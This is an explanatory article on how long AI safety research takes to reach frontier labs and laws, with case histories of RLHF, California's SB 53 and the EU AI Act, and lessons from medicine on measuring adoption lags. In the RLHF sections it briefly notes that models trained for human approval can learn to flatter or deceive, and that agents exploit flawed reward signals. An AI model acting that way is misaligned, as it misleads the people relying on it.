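# How long AI safety research takes to reach labs and governments

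## What is the lag between safety research and its use, and why does it matter?

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. A finding changes outcomes only if a company alters how it trains, tests or guards its models, or a government writes a rule and makes companies follow it. Both take time. The adoption lag is the time between a specified research event and a specified use of that research.

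The lag between safety research and its use can't be measured until its start and end are defined. Suppose a paper proposes a method, a company tries it on its own models and then builds it into a product as the default, and competitors later do the same. Observers may start the clock at the first proposal or at the first convincing demonstration on a large model, and stop it at first use or only when most of the leading companies have followed. Depending on these choices, they will correctly report very different lags for the same history.

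The measured lag can vary by years depending on which paper the count starts from, as the training method that turned language models into usable assistants shows. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that models made with this method had become the default for its customers. That was more than four years after the 2017 paper that is the earliest of OpenAI's own alignment research cited in the announcement. The technical paper on the same work, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is dated five weeks after the announcement, so counting from it gives a negative lag.

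Some findings have not yet been used. Statisticians call these cases right-censored because the lag is longer than the time elapsed so far, but its full length is unknown. Leaving these cases out of an average makes adoption look faster than it is.

### What companies adopt

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They do a good deal of safety research themselves, so the people who make a finding often work at the same company as the people who might use it.

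OpenAI's method in the example above is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model is first trained to predict the next word in internet text, which gives it no particular tendency to do what a user asks. So OpenAI hired people to write examples of good answers and trained the model further on them (supervised fine-tuning). The same workforce then ranked several of the model's answers to a prompt from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that would score higher.

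Other safety research produces tests, including dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. One way to run such an evaluation is to give some people the model and others only an internet connection, set both groups the same task and compare how far they get. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A lab usually reports such results in a system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

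A safety framework is a lab's published policy stating which test results trigger which safeguards. It consists largely of if-then commitments. For example, if an evaluation shows that a model could meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the company will strengthen its security, control access to the model and monitor its use. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Publication is a convenient end point for measuring the lag because it has a date, but it shows only that a company has accepted the idea on paper. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders have done little to check whether companies keep to their frameworks, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists.

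### From a bill to its enforcement

The lag between safety research and a law can be measured to any of several dates, such as the law's introduction, its signing or the day it takes effect. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, moved quickly, taking effect just under a year after its introduction. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records the bill's progress. Its sponsor introduced it on 7 January 2025, and committees in both chambers heard and amended it. The Senate passed it on 28 May and the Assembly on 12 September, the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes a day later, and the governor signed it on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's attorney general enforces it through civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison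 Foerster's summary, *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

The European Union's AI Act went through the same stages over a much longer period. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for providers of general-purpose models did not take effect until their application date, 2 August 2025. Enforcement of those duties began on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

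In the year between application and enforcement, companies had to comply although the Commission could not yet punish them. During that year, its AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes such talks as still the Commission's preferred tool. Since August 2026, the Commission can also demand information, require changes, order a company to withdraw a model, or impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Application dates can also move after a law has passed. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the rules for one class of high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

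### Three separate delays

People who complain that safety work moves too slowly may mean the delay from research to company practice, from research to law, or from a new AI capability to law. These delays have different causes, and the length of one is poor evidence about the length of another.

In most places, nothing requires a lab to use a safety finding. A lab may use its own researchers' result before they publish it, as OpenAI did, or ignore an outsider's for years. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside evaluators depend on companies' voluntary cooperation to test unreleased models, which gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that two research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, say labs have in many instances not deployed internal safeguards. Chan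 and Manning have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, but their claim does not come with a count of labs or safeguards.

The delay from research to law can look very short if the count starts late. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader predecessor to SB 53, he convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. He signed SB 53 about three months later, and a California State Assembly committee analysis presents the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. But the bill had been before the legislature since January, and its central requirement, that developers publish frameworks, was older than both the bill and the report. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made published frameworks a voluntary best practice,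 but objected that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Companies had therefore adopted the idea before it became law. The act also builds on existing practice by accepting a system card as the report that developers must publish with each new frontier model.

The delay from a new AI capability to a law can be measured without considering research. The most explicit attempt to do so is *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It divides the time after a capability is announced into a recognition lag, which ends at the first official acknowledgement, and a response lag, which runs from that acknowledgement to the first binding rule. The recognition lag can be negative. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the post counts this as advance recognition, although the proposal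 had no provisions for general-purpose models and legislators had to add a chapter on them during the negotiations.

Figures of this kind measure how fast governments react to events. A government can respond within months to a widely discussed product without any official having read a safety paper, while a well-supported finding can go unused for years because nothing has drawn attention to it.

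### Why the length matters

Safety research can't change an irreversible decision that has already been made. One such decision is whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run it. Researchers have studied how to filter harmful material out of training data so that a model never acquires certain dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues consider this filtering useful for models with public weights, though imperfect. If a company has this research before it trains a model, it can change what it releases. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can't recall the copies, and the research can help only with the next model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can still retrain or withdraw the model when a flaw is found.

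Many decisions fall between these. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Such thresholds rest on the idea that training compute tracks capability. Bengio and colleagues warn that this idea may be weakening, because developers now also gain capability by using more compute when a model answers. They use the example to illustrate a general mismatch between the best systems, which improve significantly from month to month, and major legislation, which typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year in light of recent evidence and recommend changes, so late research can still influence the definition, although the legislature would have to act on the recommendation.

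A shorter lag is not necessarily better. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they leave people unprotected in the meantime. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on regulating transformative AI, warns more strongly against waiting, arguing that a government that acts too late may no longer be able to govern the technology meaningfully. Scholars of technology have long known a version of this problem as the Collingridge dilemma. A young technology is easy to steer, but nobody can yet foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change.

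Companies face the same trade-off on a smaller scale. OpenAI kept its RLHF models in beta for more than a year before making them the default, and presumably spent some of that time finding out whether they worked for customers. Every company that adopts RLHF also has to deal with a known fault, which is that a model trained too hard for human approval can learn to flatter or deceive. Part of any lag is therefore time well spent on checking, but it is harder to establish how much of the delay in a given case went into it.

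### What evidence exists

Nobody appears to have published a dataset that follows AI safety papers from publication to adoption. The best substitutes are individual cases, such as RLHF and SB 53, whose events can be dated to the day from company announcements or legislative records. These cases are a biased sample because people reconstruct the history of ideas that succeeded. A few successes are little guide to how long a typical finding takes to be adopted or how many are never adopted.

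A few partial datasets measure how much safety research there is and what it is about, but not when anyone used it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), for example, draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI that five large AI companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025, and sorts the 1,178 on safety and reliability by subject.

Failure First's *How long does it take for a government to respond* tracks 90 AI failures and vulnerabilities from their first public documentation until an enforcement body could act on them. Only nine had reached that point, after a median of 2,032 days (about 5.6 years) and a range of 65 to 3,008 days. The median leaves out the 81 unfinished cases, so it probably understates the usual wait. The project is small, and its dates need checking. A later update, *Governance lag embodied AI*, gives February 2026 as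 the date when the AI Act's first prohibitions became enforceable, but the European Commission's timeline shows that they applied from February 2025 and that enforcement started in August 2026.

The only evidence for much of what happens inside companies is the word of people who work there or alongside them. Bengio and colleagues identify gaps in the evidence on how far companies fulfill their voluntary commitments and what keeps them from doing so fully.

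Published figures for the lag range from a few months to more than five years. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* gives five months between the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and a binding Chinese rule, while Failure First's median is more than five years. The figures start and stop at different events, so much of the range may come from how the lag is measured rather than how fast institutions act.

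## How can the lag be measured, and what have other fields found?

The best-known measurement of the lag between research and practice comes from medicine, where evidence supposedly takes an average of 17 years to reach patients. Health researchers often repeat this figure. In *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) examined 135 articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cite the figure's original source, and found that 77 cite it specifically for the 17 years. The source supports a narrower claim, and the figure's history shows why any lag is difficult to measure.

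### Where the 17 years come from

The 17-year figure comes from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000), which added up the durations of successive stages between original research and clinical use. Other researchers had measured these stages separately, on different topics and in different years, so nobody had followed one set of findings through every stage. The study behind one stage gave a range of 6 to 13 years. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) calculated that allowing for this range could raise the total from 17 years to 23.

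That study concerned drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack, and the delay reported from it depends heavily on the start event. Balas and Boren cite it for a delay of 13 years between trials that indicated the drugs worked and experts recommending them. Morris and colleagues cite it for a delay of six years, counted from a review of the evidence.

Balas and Boren also made their own calculation for nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and eye examinations for people with diabetes. For each one, they took a recent rate of use and divided it by the number of years between a landmark clinical trial and that figure. The nine results averaged 3.2 percentage points of growth a year. At that pace, a procedure that starts from zero takes 15.6 years to reach a 50% rate of use. They estimated that evidence needs at least 6.3 years to get into reviews and textbooks,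 and attributed the remaining 9.3 years to the step from textbooks to practice.

The 15.6-year figure is partly a projection. Only four of the nine procedures had passed 50% use when Balas and Boren wrote, so they assumed that use of the other five would keep growing in a straight line. The figure also depends on their choice to average the nine growth rates, which varied widely. Judging by the dates of the sources they cite, use of clot-dissolving drugs grew by about 1.1 percentage points a year and cholesterol screening by about 5.9. Averaging the time each procedure would need to reach 50% at its own rate gives about 20 years from the same table.

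*Crossing the Quality Chasm* (National Academies Press, 2001), a report on American health care, cited Balas and Boren for a lag of "about 15 to 20 years" between the discovery of a better treatment and its routine use. But their calculation for nine procedures starts at a landmark trial, which may come long after the discovery.

*Revisiting time to translation* (Khan, Chambers and Neta, 2021) kept the 50% threshold but replaced the straight line with data on actual use. The five cancer prevention and screening practices with enough data took 13 to 21 years to get from a landmark study to 50% use, with an average of 15.

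Mammography was the slowest. Khan and colleagues counted from a 1971 paper on the first American trial to show that screening reduces deaths from breast cancer, and use passed 50% in 1992, 21 years later. Balas and Boren had started from a 1982 paper with longer follow-up, which would make the lag ten years. For bowel cancer screening, Khan and colleagues' starting point gives the shorter lag. They counted 15 years from a 1993 trial of a test for hidden blood in stool, whereas the 1986 trial that Balas and Boren chose would give 22.

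The measured lag also depends on which end event is chosen. More than half of Americans aged 50 to 75 were up to date with bowel cancer screening by 2008, but non-Hispanic white Americans had reached that level in 2005 and Hispanic Americans did not reach it until 2018. It also matters whether the end event is common use or a published guideline. By 1992, 13 years after the landmark trial of doctors' advice to quit smoking, 51% of smokers who had seen a doctor in the past year were getting such advice. The first evidence-based guideline recommending it came out four years later, so a study that used the guideline as the end event would report a lag of 17 years, even though the practice was already common after 13.

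Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found few of them comparable. Some measured the time from a trial's ethical approval to its publication, others from a drug's chemical synthesis to its regulatory approval. Only one study measured the lag up to use in practice. Still, three sources arrived at 17 years by different methods. One was Balas and Boren's sum. Another traced advances in the care of newborns back through four generations of papers and found lags of 13 to 21 years. The third gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market. Morris and colleagues suggest that the agreement may partly reflect the limits of citation indexes, records and people's memories, which make longer lags hard to detect.

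Many of these studies measure the lag from publication, so they leave out the time before it, which varies between findings. In one review that Morris and colleagues discuss, clinical trials took four to five years to be published if their results were positive and six to eight if they were negative or null. If AI safety research follows a similar pattern, measuring from publication would miss some of the delay in learning that a safeguard doesn't work.

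Medicine's figures don't carry over directly to AI. Balas and Boren estimate that more than half of the delay comes after the evidence has reached the textbooks, while large numbers of doctors change what they do. A frontier lab can change a model for all its users with a single release, so going from first use to general use within one company could be very quick, though persuading the company to make the change may still take years.

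### Products, patents and policy documents

Companies turning university research into products are a closer parallel. In *Academic research and industrial innovation*, Mansfield (1991) surveyed a random sample of 76 large American firms in seven manufacturing industries, including drugs and oil. He asked their heads of research which of the products and processes they introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have come at least a year later without recent academic research. These made up about 11% of new products and 9% of new processes. He also obtained each firm's average time from the academic finding to the first commercial introduction, and the mean across the industries was about seven years.

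Larger firms were slower in Mansfield's regression, where each additional billion dollars of annual sales was associated with about 0.4 more years of delay, so a firm with sales of $10 billion would take roughly nine and a half years. But firm size and whether the firm was a metals company together explained only 30% of the variation. According to AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation*, a summary of Mansfield's follow-up survey of 77 firms, the lag was significantly shorter for innovations introduced between 1986 and 1994.

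Mansfield's result doesn't show that manufacturers are ten years faster than hospitals. When a product depended on several findings, he counted from the last of them, and he stopped at the first sale, when few customers had the product. He also counted research as "recent" only if it was done within 15 years of the product's introduction, so his sample couldn't contain a longer lag. This limit may matter less than it seems to, because an earlier study without it found an average lag of 7.2 years. However, Mansfield cautions that the two sets of data differ in other ways.

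Patents allow much larger samples, because applicants in the United States must disclose earlier work relevant to their invention, including scientific papers. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) searched patents for citations to 23,432 papers from four leading conferences on human-computer interaction, the field that designs and tests the ways people use computers. One in five papers had been cited, by a total of 30,660 patents. The average lag between paper and patent was 10.5 years, with a standard deviation of 6.8.

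Cao and colleagues counted backward from each patent to the papers it cites, because they could not know which uncited papers would be cited later. This measures the age of the research that inventors cite, which is not the same as how long a typical new paper takes to be cited in a patent. It is also unclear which patent date they used. They describe the method using the issue date but state the result using the filing date, which can be years earlier.

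They also report that the median lag grew from about 5 years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 in 2014. Some of that growth was inevitable because their collection of papers starts in 1980, so a patent from 1989 could only cite papers in it up to nine years old, while a patent from 2014 could cite papers up to 34 years old. Any study of AI safety that counts backward would have the same problem, since most of the field's papers are recent. Its measured lags would start short and lengthen as the literature aged, even if companies were adopting findings no more slowly than before.

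The equivalent for governments is to look at which papers policy documents cite. Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, analyzed 4.5 million documents from governments, international bodies and think tanks. The documents came from Overton, a commercial database for which Adie works. The cited papers were about ten years old on average, and this hardly changed between 2000 and 2020. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, found that policy documents in the same database had cited only 3.9% of more than 18 million papers from 2010 to 2019.

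Szomszor and Adie also counted forward from the papers. Citations to papers from 2005 peaked after seven years, those to papers from 2010 after four, and those to papers from 2015 after two. They suspect that governments only appear to be speeding up because the database contains more documents from recent years. The 2015 papers also had only about six years to collect citations, so a later peak would not have shown up.

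The choice of average also matters, because a few very old citations can raise the mean by years without changing the most frequent value. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) used the most frequent citation lag to measure how quickly science spreads through the American economy, and found it was about three years both between universities and between firms and universities.

### Hindsight and missing failures

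Anyone who already knows how a case turned out can choose an end event that makes it look fast or slow. To prevent this, researchers can fix the end event, and the rule for choosing the start event, before they look up any dates. Khan and colleagues partly did this by taking the 50% threshold from Balas and Boren, so they could not adjust it to fit their results. But they found each landmark study by working backward from the references in clinical guidelines, so they could only find research that had made it into a guideline.

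Measuring lags only for treatments that reached wide use hides how rarely research gets that far. The review *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study that instead started with 101 articles published in six leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983, all of which clearly promised a major medical application. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of these technologies in a published randomized trial, and 19 had at least one positive result. When the review appeared, five were in licensed use and only one was in wide use.

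The same contrast appears in *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, which cites research showing that only a quarter of promising, high-impact discoveries had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. For discoveries that did lead to a highly cited human study, the median wait was 24 years. That median covers only the successes, so it can't be used to forecast how long a new discovery will take.

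Among the 101 articles, those with an author from industry were about ten times as likely to lead to experiments in humans. Companies may push their own research harder, or they may join projects that already look promising. Either way, a similar pattern probably holds in AI, where frontier labs write many of the safety papers themselves. Case histories that start from the labs' own papers are likely to make adoption look faster and more common than it is for outsiders' work.

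A fair study of AI safety would therefore select findings when they are new, for example by taking every paper from certain conferences in a given year that proposed a safeguard. It would follow all of them, including those that nobody used.

### Counting the unfinished cases

Some findings will still be unused when a study like this ends, and these cases are called right-censored. Researchers usually include them by using the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which is used in medicine when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Here it would estimate the share of findings that are still unused at each point in time.

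Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers follow five safety techniques from publication. Companies adopt three of them after 4, 11 and 55 months. The other two are more recent and are still unadopted when the data end, 24 and 36 months after publication. The median for the three adopted techniques is 11 months, which suggests that adoption usually takes less than a year.

The estimator works through the cases in order of time. Whenever an adoption occurs, it calculates the fraction of waiting techniques that remain unadopted. If n techniques were waiting just before that moment and companies adopted d of them, the fraction is 1 − d/n. The estimator multiplies each fraction by the previous result, and the running product, called the survival value, is the estimated share of techniques not yet adopted.

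| Months since publication | Techniques still waiting just before | What happens | Fraction that goes on waiting | Survival value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | One adoption | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 4 | One adoption | 3/4 | 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 |
| 24 | 3 | Data end for one technique | No calculation | 0.6 |
| 36 | 2 | Data end for one technique | No calculation | 0.6 |
| 55 | 1 | One adoption | 0/1 | 0.6 × 0 = 0 |

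The survival value stays the same at 24 and 36 months because the two techniques that leave observation at those times have not been adopted. They still affect the result because they were among the techniques waiting at 4 and 11 months. Without them, the survival value at 11 months would have been about 0.33 instead of 0.6.

The estimated median is 55 months, the first point at which the survival value is 0.5 or lower. This is five times the median of the finished cases.

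This estimate is fragile because it depends entirely on the one technique that researchers followed for longest. If no company had adopted that technique by the time the data ended, the survival value would have stayed at 0.6 and there would be no median to report. The true median for these five techniques could also be much lower than 55 months. It is the third-fastest adoption time, which could belong to the technique last observed at 24 months if a company adopts it in month 25. The data therefore show only that the median lies between 24 and 55 months.

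With so few cases, it is safer to report how many techniques companies had adopted by a fixed date. Researchers followed all five techniques for at least 24 months, and companies adopted two (40%) in that time. Calculating this share doesn't require an estimator. Kaplan-Meier becomes useful with dozens of cases of different ages, when requiring the same follow-up for all would mean discarding much of the data.

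The method also assumes that techniques that drop out of observation have the same prospects as those that remain, which is doubtful in AI. The unfinished cases are mostly the newest, and if companies have become quicker or slower to adopt research, a technique from five years ago is a poor guide to how long the new ones will take. Some techniques will never be adopted because something better has replaced them, and treating these as still waiting overstates their chances. Khan and colleagues ran into this problem with cancer treatments and left them out because new evidence changed the guidelines too quickly to track use.

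### Citations and hidden use

Citations are convenient because databases contain millions of them, but a citation does not show that anyone used the research. Patent examiners and attorneys add references that the inventors may never have read. Cao and colleagues tried to account for this by separately counting papers cited in a patent's text, which inventors usually write themselves, rather than on its front page. By this stricter test, the share of papers with a patent citation fell from 20.1% to 4.1%. They also cite interviews with 36 inventors, who considered 44% of their patents' references to scientific work important or very important and another 34% background.

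Szomszor and Adie compared policy citations with researchers' own accounts of their influence for 67,702 publicly funded projects in Britain. Researchers tended to report more influence on policy for projects with more citations in policy documents, but the correlation was moderate (0.42) and ranged from 0.22 to 0.66 depending on the funder. Academics have an incentive to report influence to their funders, so their accounts are an imperfect check on citation counts.

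Research can also be used without being cited. Cao and colleagues found that patents had cited only 5% of papers from two of the largest AI conferences, compared with 25% for computer vision. A lab that changes how it trains a model doesn't have to patent the method or cite anyone, so the low figure is a poor measure of how much AI research companies use. Only about 12% of the policy documents in Overton cite any scholarly work, but officials may have learned about research from advisers or the press.

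Even the start event can be missing from the databases. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications in the field from 1985 to 2019 and wrote that a considerable amount of interesting work never appears in peer-reviewed outlets. Some of it appears only on blogs, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in the field, had decided not to publish most of its work. Their survey measures the growth of research and does not cover adoption.

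For frontier labs, better evidence comes from documents that describe what a company did to a particular model, such as a launch announcement or system card. But a company may use a technique for months before mentioning it, so even these documents show only the latest date by which it could have started.

Research that is used before it is published also complicates measurement, because its lag is negative. Szomszor and Adie deleted every case in which a policy document was older than the paper it cited, assuming that one of the dates was wrong. That is reasonable for policy documents, but doing the same for labs that publish research on their own products would remove some of the fastest real cases, such as OpenAI's use of RLHF before its 2022 paper.

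### A tracker with the wrong dates

*The Deployment Atlas*, a public tracker from gentic.news, attempts to measure these lags for AI techniques, including nine for alignment. For each technique, it lists an original paper, the products that use the technique and the time between the paper and each product. gentic.news promises that "every edge is sourced". The entry for Constitutional AI shows why the dataset needs checking before anyone calculates an average from it.

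Constitutional AI is a training method that Anthropic published in December 2022. The model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, which reduces the need for people to label harmful answers. Anthropic has sold models trained this way since 2023, but gentic.news' *Constitutional AI* gives the time to first commercial use as three years and names Claude Opus 4.6, dated 16 February 2026, as the first product.

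The error is visible in the entry itself, which dates Claude 3, a model from an earlier generation, two days after Claude Opus 4.6. Five of its seven deployment dates fall within the same eleven days of February 2026. Most likely, when the tracker found a statement that a model used the method, it recorded that day as the model's launch date. The statements it quotes support the link between method and product, but they contain no launch dates.

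The tracker's record for the fastest deployment is also wrong. It gives 583 days, for a technique that lets models handle longer texts, but it dates RLHF from OpenAI's March 2022 paper, which would make RLHF's lag negative.

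## How long did learning from human preferences take to reach products?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took 43, 55 or 65 months to reach a product, depending on which product you count as the first. All three periods start in June 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method. The longest is the most defensible, because the models OpenAI released before November 2022 did not use the full method, although OpenAI's announcement gave the impression that they did.

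### The 2017 method

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This works well for a video game that awards points. It is much harder for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, because it isn't clear how to write a formula that scores those tasks well, and an agent may exploit a formula that is slightly wrong. People could score the behavior themselves, but agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and having someone watch all of it would be too expensive.

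Christiano, Leike and colleagues solved this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) by training a reward model to predict people's judgments. The agent practices and receives the reward this model predicts. Meanwhile, a person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips from the practice and picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far, and the agent continues with the updated rewards.

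To learn from comparisons, the reward model needs a rule that turns rewards into predicted choices. Let R(A) be the total reward that the model predicts over clip A. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. The probability that A is preferred depends only on the difference between the two totals. If they are equal, it is 50%. If A is ahead by 1, it is 73%, and if A is ahead by 3, it is 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

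Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the actual choices:

loss = − Σ [μ(A) log P(A ≻ B) + μ(B) log P(B ≻ A)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. If the person called the clips equal, both are ½. If the model gave A a 73% chance of being chosen, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

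The method needed little human feedback. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the racing game Enduro, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. The team also used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

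They also found that people had to give feedback throughout training. When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball in play endlessly.

DeepMind and OpenAI both presented learning from human preferences as safety research. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) announced the method on 12 June as work by DeepMind's technical safety team. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) followed a day later and described it as a step toward safe AI, because people would no longer have to write goals as formulas.

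The basic idea is older than the June 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They cite 2009 experiments by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, in which people trained agents by giving them feedback, and say their own algorithm follows the same basic approach as one that Riad Akrour and colleagues published in 2012. The lag up to November 2022 would be about ten years counting from 2012, or about 13 counting from 2009. But the earlier systems handled much simpler tasks, and Akrour's relied on hand-coded features. June 2017 is a reasonable start date because Christiano and colleagues were the first to show that the idea was practical with modern neural networks.

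### From video games to language models

None of these experiments involved language. Paul Christiano, who led the work at OpenAI, wrote in an early 2023 retrospective that he had wanted to move to language models straight away. In mid-2017, his colleague Alec Radford helped him build a prototype with the language models of the time, but it did not look promising enough to scale up.

The team published its first result with language models in September 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Two of the four tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for these two tasks, and people preferred the trained model's continuations to the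 original model's 86% of the time.

The other two tasks, summarizing news articles and Reddit posts, went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from its source, which was not what the researchers wanted. The hired labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. The labelers had rewarded copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of them were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

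Ziegler and colleagues also had to keep the model from drifting into unnatural text that the reward model had never seen and could not judge. They did this by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability of that answer under the model in training, ρ(y|x) is its probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The more the model in training favors an answer that the original would rarely have given, the higher that answer must score to offset the penalty. OpenAI's later versions kept a similar penalty.

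A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues got much better summaries (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). They used models with up to 6.7 billion parameters and 64,832 comparisons, and they trained the labelers carefully, answering their questions in a shared chat room. Labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Christiano writes that at this point the method seemed ready for production.

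OpenAI next extended the method from summaries to any request a customer might make. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the resulting family of models, InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the reward model on their rankings of answers to some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, giving 6 to 36 comparisons. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of the parameters to GPT-3. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's.

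InstructGPT improved less on other safety measures. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. Without that instruction it produced no less, and when told to be toxic it produced much more. It was not significantly less biased. During training, OpenAI had put helpfulness to the user ahead of refusing harmful requests, so when this safety research was first tried on customers' requests, it largely made the product more useful.

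### Which product counts

The table shows the time from the original method, the first result with language models, and the better summaries of 2020 to each event that could count as reaching products.

| End event | How OpenAI trained the model | Months from June 2017 | Months from September 2019 | Months from September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021: an instruction-following model enters beta | Imitation of human-written answers | 43 | 16 | 4 |
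| January 2022: InstructGPT becomes the default | Imitation of human-written answers and of the model outputs that people rated highest | 55 | 28 | 16 |
| November 2022: text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT | Reward model and reinforcement learning | 65 | 38 | 26 |

OpenAI's announcement of 27 January 2022 called RLHF the "core technique" behind InstructGPT and said the models had been in beta for more than a year. But a footnote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that OpenAI trained the early versions on its customer platform only on demonstrations, which are example answers written by people. Those versions had no reward model, so the 43 months to January 2021 don't measure how long RLHF took to reach customers.

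The new default models did not use the full method either. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to its announcement that the versions available to customers used the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method". It explained the difference later in 2022 in its model index, a web page for researchers that it has since taken down. To make text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, OpenAI had asked people to rate model outputs on a seven-point scale, kept those with the top score and trained the models to imitate them along with human-written answers. Only text-davinci-003, released in November 2022, was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model.

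Even attentive readers were wrong about how the new default model had been trained. Kahn (2022) interviewed OpenAI's Jan Leike on the day of the announcement and wrote, in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, that the new default included a reward mechanism learned from human choices. Some outside researchers then spent months attributing the odd behavior of text-davinci-002 to RLHF, until the model index showed that it had been trained differently.

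January 2022 is still a defensible end event. OpenAI called the release the first application of its alignment research to its product, and people's ratings helped determine what the models learned. Leike, who by then helped lead the project, later said that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, the default model was trained partly to imitate RLHF models.

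But in 2017 Christiano and colleagues contributed a practical way to train a system on predicted human judgments, so that it could learn from far more behavior than people had time to rate. Imitating top-rated outputs does not require a reward model to predict those judgments, and OpenAI could have done it without the 2017 paper. The lag is therefore 65 months for the method itself and 55 months for the looser idea of training a product on people's ratings.

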